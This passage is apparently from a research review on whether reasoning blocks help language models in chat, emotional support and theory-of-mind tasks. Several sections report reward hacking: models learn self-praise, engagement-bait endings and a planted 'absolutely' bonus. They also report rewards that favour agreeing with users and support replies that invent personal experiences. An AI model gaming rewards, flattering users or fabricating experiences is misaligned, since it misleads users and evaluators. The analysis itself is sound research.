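| Qwen3-4B | 40.8% | 74.0% | 91.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.6% | 68.0% | 93.6% |

Before training, models of every size wrote far better greetings in thinking mode. Training then improved the results further while discouraging plans, but it also rewarded better greetings. Finding out whether dropping the plan helped would have required another training run with the same rewards and no penalty for planning.

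### Better replies or just higher scores

Reward models and judge models can share biases that users don't have, such as favoring long replies, but length does not seem to explain the chat results. After one round of TPO, the thinking model's replies averaged 1,431 characters with the specific prompt and 1,638 with the generic one, compared with 2,787 for the direct model. TPO also penalized long replies when choosing preference pairs, and the researchers report that replies grew little over the later rounds.

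In RLMT, reinforcement learning lengthened replies from the two models trained from the Llama base model by 170 words with thinking and 166 without. Models with thinking still scored higher after AlpacaEval adjusted for length and Arena-Hard adjusted for length and formatting. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, thinking raised the adjusted AlpacaEval score from 45.6 to 58.7 and the adjusted Arena-Hard score from 19.9 to 22.9.

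Other habits are harder to rule out. Bhaskar and colleagues measured how often replies contained self-praise ("Here is a comprehensive response") or ended by offering more help to keep the user engaged. Reinforcement learning made both more common, especially in the thinking model, where self-praise rose by 21.7 percentage points, compared with 11.4 in the direct model. The direct model added more bullet points, 6.8 per reply compared with 3.1 for the thinking model. Each model had apparently learned its own ways to raise its score from the reward model.

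The researchers also planted a flaw in the reward, a bonus for any reply containing the word "absolutely". After 70 training steps, the word appeared in 96% of the thinking model's outputs and 19% of the direct model's. By step 100, it appeared in about 95% of both models' outputs. If thinking helps a model learn faster what earns a reward, it can also help the model learn faster to exploit the reward's flaws.

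Human ratings would settle part of this question, but there are very few. Bhaskar and colleagues ranked three models' replies to 50 WildBench prompts without knowing which model had written which reply. The 8B thinking model beat its direct counterpart on 31 of the 50 prompts (62%). If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 12% of the time. The rankings match the judge models' results, but they can't confirm the result by themselves.

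The TPO study used no human raters. For LongWriter-Zero, three annotators generally preferred the final model to DeepSeek-R1 and a large Qwen3 model. They did not compare the runs with and without thinking, so their ratings don't measure the reasoning block's effect.

### Larger and newer models

Bhaskar and colleagues lacked the computing power to train models of 12 billion parameters or more, and no published study appears to have repeated their matched comparison on a larger chat model. LongWriter-Zero comes closest, but it covers only long-form writing. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes preference training for 8- and 14-billion-parameter models in both thinking and non-thinking modes. As in RLMT, the reward model scores only the text after the thinking block. If the model never closes the block, the reward model scores the whole unfinished output, usually low, which discourages excessive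 thinking.

Most of the newer evidence comes from comparing existing models with and without thinking. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *R2-Write*, did this on WritingBench, here scored out of 100, and on the 2025 AIME:

| Comparison | WritingBench | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, without → with thinking | 71.2 → 71.8 | 20.9 → 67.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Instruct → Thinking | 78.2 → 79.1 | 24.6 → 73.9 |
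| DeepSeek V3.1 → R1-0528 | 78.8 → 79.0 | 43.9 → 87.5 |

Thinking had a large effect on the mathematics scores but little effect on the writing scores. Liu and colleagues examined the reasoning and found that the models mostly set subgoals when writing and rarely checked their work or backtracked, though they did both in mathematics. The last two rows compare separately trained models, so they don't isolate the effect of thinking.

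The first row conflicts with *UniCreative*, which reports that Qwen3-8B scores 70.75 on WritingBench without thinking and at least 75.56 with it. The two studies nearly agree on the score without thinking, but thinking adds 0.6 points in the first row and almost 5 in *UniCreative*. Liu and colleagues switched modes by changing the system prompt, and differences in such details may explain the discrepancy.

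Thinking did better in a test of multi-turn conversation. *UniDial-EvalKit* (2026), a toolkit that combines many conversation benchmarks, reports that Gemma-4-31B and Qwen-3.6-27B scored higher on most of them in thinking mode. Thinking made Gemma's average output 3.7 times as long, up from 344 tokens, and Qwen's 5.5 times as long, up from 372. Gemma had the higher average score despite its shorter outputs.

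## Emotional support with and without a reasoning block

In July 2025, researchers at the Chinese company Tencent published *RLVER*, which named the think-then-say template. They trained a small chat model to comfort people, with and without a required reasoning block. In conversations with simulated users, the best model with a block scored 79.2 out of 100, and its counterpart without one scored 61.7. This is the most direct test of the template in emotional support, but the two models differed in more than the block, and the gap was much smaller with a different training algorithm.

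### A simulated user as the reward

Wang and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had no special training in emotional support. In each training conversation, this model played a friend, and a user simulator based on DeepSeek-V3 played someone with a problem. The simulator came from SAGE, an evaluation framework that many of the same researchers built earlier.

Every simulated user has a persona, a background story, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. There are eight kinds of intention, such as wanting practical advice, wanting someone to listen, or wanting praise for something specific. The user can hint at the intention but can't reveal it. Each turn then works as follows:

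1. The model writes a reply.
2. The simulator analyzes what the reply was trying to convey, whether it fits the hidden intention and how the user would react. It then outputs a change in emotion between −10 and +10.
3. The software adds this change to an emotion score that runs from 0 to 100.
4. The simulator writes the user's next message in a mood that matches the new score.

The conversation ends when the user is fully satisfied, when the score falls too low, or after ten turns (eight, according to the study's appendix). If e_T is the score at the end, the reward is:

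r = e_T / 100

A conversation that ends at 80 therefore earns 0.8. Wang and colleagues call these rewards "verifiable", which usually means a program can check the answer, as with a mathematics problem. These conversations have no correct answer to check against. People can read the simulator's written reasons for each change in the score, but the size of the change is still a language model's judgment.

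The reward also measures the user's mood rather than what is good for the user. In 66 of the 500 training scenarios, the user feels blameless and wants the friend to agree, so the model gets a higher reward for agreeing, regardless of what happened. In another 66, the user wants a critical analysis of the problem, so flattery doesn't work.

### Two templates

In both templates, the model is told that it is chatting with a friend and is good at making the friend feel better. It is also told to keep the conversation warm and natural, with a casual, everyday feel.

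The think-then-say template adds an instruction that the model should always think about the content and manner of its reply before giving it. The model should consider emotionally intelligent strategies, including the logic and style of the reply. It must put these thoughts between markers, or the output receives no reward.

The other template leaves all of this out but adds style advice. It describes natural replies as brief and casual, with everyday words and flexible grammar, and it encourages interjections and colloquial expressions.

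### The results

Wang and colleagues trained models with both templates, using PPO and then GRPO. They tested the models on the Sentient Benchmark, which has 100 new scenarios with the same eight kinds of intention. A conversation succeeds if the emotion score reaches 100 and fails if it falls below 10. A second test covers everyday chit-chat, and IFEval measures how well a model follows precise instructions, such as a minimum word count.

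| Model | Sentient Benchmark | Successes | Failures | Chit-chat | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.3 | 2% | 76% | 37.8 | 70.4 |
| PPO, no block | 61.7 | 24% | 23% | 53.4 | 72.3 |
| PPO, block | 79.2 | 42% | 9% | 62.1 | 68.6 |
| GRPO, no block | 68.3 | 26% | 10% | 49.2 | 72.1 |
| GRPO, block | 72.0 | 34% | 10% | 53.0 | 69.7 |

Most of the improvement came from training itself, since even the weakest trained model gained 48 points. The reasoning block added 17.5 points under PPO and 3.7 under GRPO. On chit-chat, which the models were not trained on, it added 8.7 points under PPO and 3.8 under GRPO.

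With 100 test conversations per model, chance in the test is unlikely to explain the PPO result. If the two PPO models were equally good, success rates as far apart as 42% and 24% would occur only about 1% of the time. If the two GRPO models were equally good, a gap as large as the one between their rates of 34% and 26% would occur more than a fifth of the time. The two GRPO models also failed equally often.

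On IFEval, which tests instruction following, the models with a reasoning block scored slightly lower than the original model, and those without one scored slightly higher. The gap between models with and without a block was 3.7 points under PPO and 2.4 under GRPO. IFEval has only about 500 prompts, so either gap could be due to chance, though both are in the same direction.

### A more reserved user

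The researchers repeated the PPO comparison with a more demanding simulator. The standard simulator often responds well to general encouragement. The more demanding one discloses less about what it needs, and its mood improves only when a reply addresses its hidden intention. Given the same conversations, the standard simulator reacted positively to 52.4% of replies and the more demanding one to 33.1%.

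| Simulator used in training | Test | No block | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 61.7 | 79.2 |
| Harder | Standard | 19.8 | 66.4 |
| Standard | Harder | 47.7 | 59.6 |
| Harder | Harder | 25.9 | 44.7 |

Training with the harder simulator produced worse models both with and without a reasoning block, even when the models were tested on that same simulator. Wang and colleagues suggest that a strict, reserved user gives a weak model too little feedback to learn from.

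The model without a block barely learned: its score rose only from 13.3 to 19.8. This is the study's best evidence that a block helps a model explore. When few replies earn a reward, a model that considers the user's unstated needs before replying may find the rewarded ones more often. However, one failed run could also be bad luck, and the researchers did not repeat the experiment with GRPO, which had been more stable without a block.

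### Insight and solutions

A judge model rated the trained models from 1 to 5 on five skills. Under PPO, the model with a reasoning block scored 3.56 for empathic depth, which covers recognizing and naming complex emotions, and 3.44 for core insight, which covers identifying the user's underlying needs. The model without a block did best at crafting solutions, with 3.77. Under GRPO, the skills developed more evenly, and the model with a block scored lower, at 3.10 for depth and 3.02 for insight.

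In one sample scenario, a user has proposed an idea at a meeting, received a cold response, and secretly wants sincere praise and support. The PPO model without a block offers to listen, suggests getting a bite to eat, and then proposes working on a document together. When the user hints that it would help more to hear that someone believes in them, the model goes back to improving the pitch. It doesn't praise the idea directly until its fifth reply.

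In the same scenario, the model with a block writes early on that the user feels disrespected and isolated. When the user admits they still lack confidence, the model writes in the block that they need affirmation, and its reply praises their courage in speaking up. The two conversations were chosen to illustrate a pattern, and the users' messages differ after the opening, so they don't measure how common the pattern is.

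Wang and colleagues also had DeepSeek-V3 label the support strategies in each reply. During PPO training with a reasoning block, the frequency of "deep empathy" rose from 0.8 to 6.53 on their scale, compared with 2.1 at the end of training without one. They defined a strategy's contribution as the average change in the user's emotion score after replies that used it. In the block model, the contribution of deep empathy rose to +4.09. Advice remained rare in every run, but its contribution in the block model rose from −4.0 to above zero, which suggests that the model learned when to give it.

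The label "deep empathy" covers behaviors as different as recognizing a hidden intention, restating the problem, and telling a story from the supporter's own life. A language model has no such life, so a higher count of "deep empathy" can partly reflect invented experiences.

Training shifted all four models from focusing on solutions toward focusing on empathy, according to a separate language-model rating. The PPO model with a block began to favor empathy over solutions two checkpoints before the PPO model without one. The block therefore seems to have sped up and strengthened a change the reward was already producing.

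### The learning curves and the "regularizer"

During training, Wang and colleagues tracked emotion scores on 30 conversations from the test set. With a reasoning block, PPO improved fairly steadily and reached 79.7. Without one, its score collapsed, and they give 56.7 for comparison. GRPO was stable with and without a block, and reached a high of 83.8 with one.

That 83.8 is the highest score in the study, but the same GRPO configuration scored 72.0 on all 100 test scenarios, and the researchers report 77.7 for it elsewhere. The three scores may come from different checkpoints or sets of conversations. They span 11.8 points, about three times the 3.7-point gap between the GRPO arms.

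Wang and colleagues describe the block as a "regularizer", meaning something that restricts what a model learns to keep it from settling into a poor habit. They say a model that has to consider its intentions and tone is less likely to fall back on safe phrases such as "You're not alone". The PPO curves fit this account, but GRPO was stable without a block, so a block isn't necessary for stable training. The PPO model without a block also received the highest score for specific, personal solutions, so it hadn't learned to offer only generic comfort.

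Length doesn't seem to explain the higher scores. The PPO model with a reasoning block initially generated fewer tokens than the one without, and the GRPO model with a block generated fewer for most of training.

### What else could explain the gap

The style advice in the no-block template is an obvious alternative explanation. The template calls for interjections and casual language, and the model's first reply in the sample conversation begins with "Oof". A simulated user who wants someone to understand a painful experience might score that style lower, with or without a reasoning block. The token counts suggest that the request for brevity had little effect, but they don't rule out an effect of tone. The think-then-say template also includes advice to consider emotionally intelligent strategies, which might also help a model that replies directly.

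The size of the gap also depends on the training algorithm. The 17.5-point gap is between the best run with a block and the worse of the two runs without one, which used PPO. The other run without a block used GRPO and scored 6.6 points higher, which reduces the gap to 10.9 points. An earlier checkpoint of the PPO model, from before its collapse, might have reduced it further.

Wang and colleagues report one run per configuration and no random seeds. If runs varied as much as the three Greek reasoning runs described earlier, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points, confirming a true difference of 3.7 points would take about 30 runs per arm. A difference of 17.5 points would need only two, but that calculation assumes that runs vary by a few points around an average, which doesn't fit an algorithm that sometimes collapses.

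DeepSeek-V3 simulates the user in both training and testing, so a model can raise its score by learning what DeepSeek-V3 responds to. A reasoning block might help with that as much as with empathy, just as it helped chat models discover a planted bonus for the word "absolutely" sooner. Wang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that SAGE scores correlate with a psychological questionnaire on relationship quality. But that correlation may weaken once a model is trained on the score, and no people rated the *RLVER* models.

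Later simulators show that scores depend on how the simulated user is designed. *EIBench* (2026) instructs its simulated user not to accept apologies or solutions too quickly, and normally requires several consistent turns before a large improvement. In *EmoTrace* (2026), the counselor model's empathy score rose slightly when the researchers removed part of the mechanism that gives the simulated help-seeker psychological defenses. They suspect that shallow empathy earns points more easily when the user doesn't resist it.

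*RLVER* also doesn't test a model trained with a block without one, or the reverse, so the benefit could come from learning with a block or from writing one before each reply. The model without a block made very little progress with the harder simulator, which suggests that learning plays a part. The sample conversation suggests that the block may also help as the model replies.

Some evidence favors the block. The starting model had no thinking mode that could carry over into the arm without the block, and the arm with the block did better in all four comparisons on the two main tests, as well as with the harder simulator. Bhaskar and colleagues also found an advantage in general chat, using more closely matched arms. A modest benefit is therefore plausible, but 17.5 points is probably an overestimate. No published study appears to have repeated the comparison with matched templates, several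 runs or human raters.

### Qwen3-8B with thinking on and off

Later researchers trained more models to reason about feelings before replying. Two studies from South China University of Technology also tested the hybrid model Qwen3-8B with reasoning on and off, without giving it extra training in emotional support.

She, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MindChat-R0*, trained a Chinese support model with GRPO on 4,000 posts from a counseling website. Its reasoning block covers the user's situation, their motivation and a strategy for the reply. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Empathy-R1*, used four steps: emotions and context, causes and beliefs, the user's intent, and a strategy. Both studies compared their trained model with the two modes of Qwen3-8B:

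| Study and measure | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| *MindChat-R0*, score from Qwen-Plus (out of 5) | 2.834 | 2.547 |
| *MindChat-R0*, score from GPT-4o (out of 5) | 2.465 | 2.359 |
| *MindChat-R0*, ranked first of three by people | 8.57% | 20.29% |
| *Empathy-R1*, ranked first of six by people, own test set | 16.3% | 11.4% |
| *Empathy-R1*, ranked first of six by people, PsyQA test set | 10.3% | 9.5% |

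In *MindChat-R0*, both judge models preferred the replies written without thinking. Ten human annotators ranked replies to 50 posts and put the thinking replies first more than twice as often as those written without thinking, though the average ranks were close (2.26 with thinking and 2.36 without). The published rates for finishing in the top two add up to 190% instead of 200%, so the human figures may contain an error.

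In *Empathy-R1*, 20 members of the public ranked replies to 100 posts and showed no such preference for thinking. Their average ranks slightly favored replies without thinking on one test set and replies with thinking on the other, so turning on general-purpose reasoning had no consistent effect on how people rated emotional support. The disagreement in *MindChat-R0* is also a reason to be cautious about *RLVER*, whose scores all come from language models.

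Both trained models easily beat Qwen3-8B. People ranked MindChat-R0 first 71.14% of the time. They ranked Empathy-R1 first 44.3% of the time on its own test set and 37.5% on PsyQA. But both models had also trained on emotional support, so these results don't show how much the reasoning helped. She et al. did not train a version without reasoning. Their reward also came from Qwen-Plus, which was later one of the two judges.

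### An ablation that counts words

Yao and colleagues did test the reasoning step, by training a second model without the four-step prompt. They compared the two models using automatic measures. BLEU-1, METEOR and ROUGE-L measure overlap with replies that people had written to the same posts, while Distinct-1 measures variety of vocabulary:

| Measure | Without the four steps | With the four steps |
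|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.296 | 0.314 |
| METEOR | 0.309 | 0.314 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.054 | 0.045 |
| Distinct-1 | 0.345 | 0.375 |

The differences are small and come from a single random seed. Yao and colleagues take the higher BLEU-1 score as evidence that the reasoning brings replies closer to those of professionals, and interpret the lower ROUGE-L score as a sign of more original phrasing. Both scores measure overlap with reference replies, so they are treating both more overlap and less overlap as evidence that the reasoning helps.

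Word overlap with a counselor's reply doesn't reliably show whether a reply is comforting or tactless. *FACES* (2026), a study of emotional support that uses images as well as text, found that removing the format constraint from its reward raised two overlap measures but substantially reduced semantic quality and diversity. Human ratings would have been more informative, but Yao and colleagues' 20 annotators compared the finished model only with other systems, not with the version trained without the format constraint.

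### Prompts that structure the reasoning

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PEER*, tested a similar structure on models they had not trained. Their prompt asks for three steps before the reply: analyze the conversation so far, infer the user's emotional state, and choose a strategy. They compared it with an ordinary empathetic-companion prompt on two benchmarks, SAGE and ESC-Eval. On SAGE, either DeepSeek-V3 or GPT-4o played the simulated user. On ESC-Eval, judge models score five-round conversations.

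| Model | SAGE, ordinary → three-step | ESC-Eval, ordinary → three-step |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 | 34.0 → 48.7 | 75.6 → 84.6 |
| Qwen3-VL | 72.5 → 68.4 | 84.2 → 83.8 |
| InternLM3 | 43.0 → 48.4 | 74.1 → 77.6 |
| Qwen3 | 44.8 → 52.3 | 82.7 → 77.6 |

Only the first two rows compare reasoning with direct replies, because InternLM3 and Qwen3 were already in reasoning mode under the ordinary prompt. The three steps helped InternVL3.5 a lot and slightly hurt Qwen3-VL, which started with a much higher score. In all four models, the structured prompt made replies more human-like but less diverse. For Qwen3, the diversity score fell from 83.9 to 55.1.

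These steps can also be wrong. Human checkers marked 25.5% of the GPT-4o reasoning steps in the test set as incorrect. A model that misjudges the user's emotion in its block may then write a reply that suits the wrong emotion.

*PEER* also trained Qwen3-VL-8B to use the three steps. Its SAGE score fell from 72.5 with direct replies to 26.0 after supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning brought it back to 73.5, but it rose clearly above the original model's score only when a penalty for repetitive replies was added, reaching 85.1. Wang and colleagues did not train a model with the same rewards and no reasoning, so they can't tell how much the steps contributed.

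### Choosing what to think about

A fixed set of steps can force a model to write about things that don't matter. *Flexible Thinking for Multimodal Emotional Support Conversation via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that can choose among four topics: the visual scene, the user's emotion, the user's situation and the strategy for the reply. If a client is talking calmly, for example, the model can skip the scene and the emotion.

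They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on examples of such reasoning written by GPT-4o, then applied GRPO. The reward was higher when the final reply resembled what a therapist had said in the same scene and when it used similar support skills. The scenes came from the television series *In Treatment*, so scriptwriters wrote the therapist's lines.

| Reasoning during training | BLEU-2 | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
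|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen from four topics | 10.18 | 22.76 | 19.54 |
| All four topics every time | 9.17 | 21.62 | 18.79 |
| No set topics | 8.66 | 20.15 | 15.57 |

All three versions wrote a reasoning block, so the table compares kinds of reasoning and does not show how replies with reasoning differ from replies without it. The reward included ROUGE-L, which makes gains on that measure easier to obtain.

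Human evaluators preferred the flexible model's replies to the fixed model's. Two experts also compared the models' reasoning and found the flexible model's more useful in 23% of cases, less useful in 16%, and equally useful in 61%. Coherence was tied in 89% of comparisons. Choosing topics therefore made little visible difference to the quality of most reasoning blocks.

### Imitating reasoning and being rewarded for it

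In several of these studies, training a model to copy examples of empathetic reasoning did not help by itself. Qwen3-VL's score fell sharply in *PEER*. In *Empathy-R1*, supervised fine-tuning lowered all four automatic measures, and their average rose above its original value only after reinforcement learning. The model trained on flexible thinking scored 19.58 on ROUGE-L before reinforcement learning, slightly below the 20.30 that a conventionally fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL scored.

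*ESCRAG-R1* (2026) is an exception. Its 3-billion-parameter model initially scored 7.12, then 8.14 after fine-tuning on structured reasoning and replies, and 8.35 after GRPO. That model was smaller and may have had more to learn from the example replies. None of these comparisons separates the effect of copying the reasoning from that of copying the replies.

The rewards in these studies also differ in what they score. *RLVER* rewards only the outcome of the conversation once the format is correct. *PEER* gives up to 1.5 points for correct reasoning steps and 0.5 for the reply, in addition to a point for format. Ji, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE-ED*, use PPO with a reward that has no term for the quality of the reply:

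R = format × (1 + emotion + strategy)

Each term is 1 if correct and 0 if not. A model that names the expected emotion and strategy can therefore earn the maximum of 3 even if its reply is bad. Supervised fine-tuning has already taught the model to write replies, but this reward doesn't directly encourage better ones.

Other recent systems use similar structures. *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations* (2026) puts context, cognition, emotion and a support plan before each reply. In *EmoLLM* (2026), removing a structure for reasoning about how the user appraises events lowered scores for the user's emotional state and for the empathy of the replies. That result supports the structure, but the ablation doesn't include a model trained to reply directly.

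On a related task, however, *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) found that a model recognized emotions better when trained without thinking in either the fine-tuning examples or the reinforcement learning. The researchers suggest that the reasoning examples contained errors, and that writing the extra text distracted the model from the emotion labels that earned the reward. Errors in reasoning could also mislead a supportive reply. Distraction may matter less in emotional support, because a supportive reply requires decisions about tone, timing and whether to give advice, while an emotion label is only a word or two.

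## Inferring what other people believe and mean

Theory of mind is the ability to infer what others believe, want, intend or feel. It is one of the skills behind a comforting reply, and it is easier to test than whether the reply comforts someone, which is a matter of judgment. Many theory-of-mind questions have a correct answer that a program can check, so training and testing with these questions don't require a judge model or a user simulator.

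In a story from OpenToM, a benchmark of short narratives, Ruben and Gael see some grapes in an envelope in an attic. Ruben leaves, and Gael moves the grapes. A first-order question is where Ruben thinks the grapes are. The answer is the envelope, because he didn't see Gael move them. A second-order question is where Gael thinks that Ruben thinks the grapes are. If Ruben secretly watched through the keyhole, the answer is still the envelope, but Gael's belief is false because Ruben knows the grapes were moved.

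These questions are social because the answers depend on what each person knows, not on where the grapes are. Like the apple problem, they give a model something to track in a reasoning block, in this case who was in the room at each step of the story. Questions about how someone feels usually have fewer steps to trace.

### Training with and without thinking

*From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (ICML 2026) comes close to a matched ablation. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 instruct models with and without a reasoning block, rewarding correct answers. They also fine-tuned models on the correct answers without any reasoning. Each score below is an average of three runs. ToMATO, the second benchmark, consists of questions about the mental states of characters in conversations.

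| Benchmark and model | Before training | Fine-tuned on answers | GRPO, no thinking | GRPO, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenToM, 7B | 46.4 | 83.1 | 78.7 | 89.1 |
| OpenToM, 3B | 40.6 | 77.4 | 60.1 | 83.0 |
| ToMATO, 7B | 67.5 | 87.9 | 87.1 | 90.0 |

Thinking gave the best result each time. But in the 7B model, much of its 10.4-point lead over GRPO without thinking on OpenToM comes from one type of question:

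| OpenToM questions, 7B model | Fine-tuned on answers | GRPO, no thinking | GRPO, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order, about objects | 95.0 | 92.7 | 95.0 |
| Second-order, about objects | 77.3 | 79.0 | 87.7 |
| Attitude | 65 | 36 | 76 |

Attitude questions ask whether a character feels positive, neutral or negative about what happened. In one story, Matthew loves bananas and wants them within easy reach, but someone moves the banana away. Without the attitude questions, the gap between the two GRPO models shrinks to 5.5 points.

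The model trained with GRPO but without a reasoning block scored 36 on attitude, the same as before training and close to chance. Fine-tuning on answers raised the score to 65, so a model can learn to answer these questions without reasoning. Without the block, the model may have often given the same answer, such as "neutral", in all eight attempts at a question, which would leave GRPO no differences to learn from. If so, the block may have helped by making the answers more varied during training, and may not have been necessary for answering.

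The 3B model failed to improve on more types of question. On second-order questions about whether an object was still in its original place, it scored 50 both before and after GRPO without thinking, but 81 after fine-tuning on answers. The 23-point gap between the two 3B GRPO models therefore reflects how poorly the one trained without thinking learned, as well as any benefit of reasoning. The GRPO arms also weren't fully matched, as noted earlier, so the thinking models' lead over the fine-tuned ones may be a better guide to what reasoning adds. That lead was about 6 points on OpenToM and 2 on ToMATO, though these models also differ in training method.

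Thinking models did better on unfamiliar questions. After training on only first-order OpenToM questions, the thinking model scored 74.3 on second-order ones and the fine-tuned model scored 65.3. The researchers also made small changes to the stories that reversed the correct answer, such as replacing "like" with "dislike". The thinking model's OpenToM score then fell by 7.9 points and the fine-tuned model's by 17.1. But neither test included a model trained with GRPO but without thinking, so the advantage could come from reinforcement learning.

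The reasoning blocks contained useful information. When the researchers removed the final answers and gave the blocks to the untrained 7B model, its OpenToM score rose from 46.4 to 74.7. However, a block can reveal the conclusion before the final answer, so the untrained model may have just copied it.

### Datasets that don't require theory of mind

The ranking reversed when the researchers trained the 7B model on another dataset, ExploreToM. The model scored 94.3 with thinking, 95.8 after fine-tuning on answers, and 96.1 with GRPO and no thinking.

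Most questions in the ExploreToM dataset can be answered without considering what anyone believes. If a story mentions only one room, for example, that room is almost always the answer to a question about rooms. This rule and a second one, choosing the last container mentioned, together give the right answer for 87% of the dataset. A model that has learned such rules has little to gain from reasoning about the characters.

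Training on ExploreToM didn't help the models on HiToM, a benchmark with questions up to the fourth order. The untrained 7B model scored 43.6, and the three trained versions scored between 34.0 and 35.3. Judge models rated the logical consistency of the thinking model's reasoning at 1.0 out of 10, down from 4.5 before training. The reward depended on the answer and the format, so the reasoning could get worse while the score went up.

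The researchers found shortcuts in four of the eight datasets they checked, including HiToM, where a single rule answers 95% of questions. A year earlier, Lu and colleagues had trained models on HiToM and ExploreToM and found that fine-tuning did better than reinforcement learning. The researchers suggest shortcuts explain that result. Shortcuts are less of a problem in tests of models that haven't trained on the dataset, because those models couldn't have learned the rules from it.

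### Existing models with thinking on and off

In February 2026, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, compared nine existing models without training them on theory of mind. They used HiToM, ToMATO and ToMBench, which covers a broad range of mental states. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Without → with thinking | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
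|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 55.8 → 48.1 | 70.5 → 64.8 | 67.4 → 72.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 58.6 → 68.0 | 73.2 → 71.4 | 75.4 → 77.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 69.4 → 54.9 | 78.2 → 74.9 | 76.3 → 80.1 |
| GPT-4o → o3 | 60.7 → 74.7 | 82.2 → 81.7 | 79.7 → 81.8 |
| GPT-4o → o4-mini | 60.7 → 54.7 | 82.2 → 79.2 | 79.7 → 80.3 |

In every row, the reasoning model or mode did better on ToMBench and worse on ToMATO. Results on HiToM were mixed. Only the two Qwen3 rows compare the same weights with and without reasoning.

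The losses were largest on the more complex questions. On ToMATO, thinking lowered Qwen3-8B's score by about 2 points on first-order questions and 9 on second-order ones. On HiToM, DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than V3 on first-order questions (76.2% vs. 65.0%) but far lower on fourth-order questions (19.6% vs. 60.8%).

More reasoning could also make the same model worse. OpenAI's o3 had 83.8% accuracy on HiToM at the lowest reasoning effort and 69.3% at the highest. The effort setting made little difference on the other two benchmarks.

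### Did the models run out of tokens?

Gong and colleagues conclude that prolonged reasoning about mental states tends to collapse. However, they limited outputs to 2,048 tokens wherever they could change the setting, which is roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters at four to five characters per token. DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on HiToM cluster in this range, so some may have been cut off before reaching an answer.

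The study doesn't report how many outputs hit the limit. It says the baseline for one experiment had no token limit, so the 2,048-token setting may not have applied throughout. But unfinished outputs could also easily explain that experiment's results. The researchers stopped the reasoning after a set number of tokens, closed the block and made the model answer. With a cap of 1,500 tokens, Qwen3-8B scored 70.6% on HiToM, compared with its usual 48.1% with thinking and 55.8% without it. The best cap for Qwen3-32B was 2,000 tokens, just below the 2,048-token output limit. If that limit applied, a 2,000-token cap would remove almost no reasoning but would guarantee an answer.

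The limit may also explain part of o3's decline, if the model's hidden reasoning counted toward it. On ToMATO, though, there is no sign that the limit masked a benefit from thinking. Qwen3-32B scored 72.8% with a 1,000-token cap, 71.4% with unrestricted thinking and 73.2% with no thinking. The cautious reading is that thinking didn't help on ToMATO, and that the size of the losses on HiToM is unreliable.

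Gong and colleagues give another reason for the losses. HiToM questions can list 15 possible answers, and the thinking models often searched the list for one they could justify instead of working through the story. When they removed the options, DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 54.9% to 69.1% and Qwen3-8B's score with thinking rose from 48.1% to 62.9%, while Qwen3-8B's score without thinking fell from 55.7% to 51.0%. Considering 15 options also takes many tokens, so removing them may have helped the models finish. Either way, the problem should matter less in conversation, where users rarely supply a list of answers.

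Slow-to-Fast, one of the researchers' two remedies, counts how often the model writes "wait". When the model is about to write it a third time, Slow-to-Fast inserts a sentence telling it to answer. This raised Qwen3-8B's score from 48.1% to 55.7% on HiToM and from 64.8% to 70.0% on ToMATO, about the same as its scores without thinking. On ToMBench, where thinking had already helped, it made almost no difference to Qwen3-8B and lowered the score of a distilled Llama model by 2.9 points.

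Think-to-Match goes further and hides the options until the model has finished reasoning. It helped on HiToM but not on the other two benchmarks, whose questions are more open-ended. For example, a model asked why one character smiled at another can come up with a plausible reason that isn't among the options.

A little prompted thinking also helped on HiToM. With its thinking mode off, Qwen3-32B improved from 52.5% to 64.7% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and DeepSeek-V3 improved from 66.5% to 72.3%. But the baselines are 6.1 and 2.9 points lower than the same models' scores in the main comparison. If scores can vary this much between experiments, many of the smaller differences in the study are weak evidence of real effects.

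### Taking "some" literally

Someone who says "some students passed" usually means that not all of them did. The sentence would be literally true even if everyone had passed, but a speaker who knew that would have said "all". Linguists call this inference, from a speaker's use of a weaker word to the conclusion that a stronger one doesn't apply, a scalar implicature. Similarly, "tea or coffee" usually means one and not both.

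*Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how thinking affects these inferences. A typical question gives a sentence such as "Some boys play" and asks whether the speaker believes that not all boys play. "Yes" reflects the everyday reading and "no" the literal one. Both are defensible, so the study measured which reading a model chose, not whether its answer was correct.

The researchers used a dose design that ranged from no thinking to letting the model finish on its own, with a safety limit of 8,192 tokens. The table shows how each dose changed the share of everyday readings in Qwen3-8B, in percentage points relative to no thinking:

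| Amount of thinking | "Some" | "Or" |
|---|---|---|
| 128 tokens | +37.2 | +4.0 |
| 512 tokens | +5.1 | −15.2 |
| 1,024 tokens | −21.8 | −31.3 |
| Until the model finished | −28.2 | −36.4 |

A short reasoning block made the model read "some" much more as people do, while a long one made it read both "some" and "or" in their strict logical sense. Full thinking made readings of "some" or "or" significantly more literal in 30 of 40 open models. Four models became less literal, and most of the rest showed no clear change. In GPT-5, high reasoning effort reduced everyday readings of "some" by 20.6 points and of "or" by 18.8 points, compared with minimal effort.

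To see where the reading changed, the researchers also cut finished reasoning blocks at different points and had the model answer from what was left. With the whole block removed, Qwen3-8B chose the everyday reading of "some" 35.8% of the time. This rose to 52.0% with the first 128 tokens and fell to 1.1% with the full block. In about two thirds of the blocks, at least one early cut led to the everyday reading while the full block led to the literal one. The model apparently started with the everyday reading, then switched to the literal one when it checked what "some" strictly implies.

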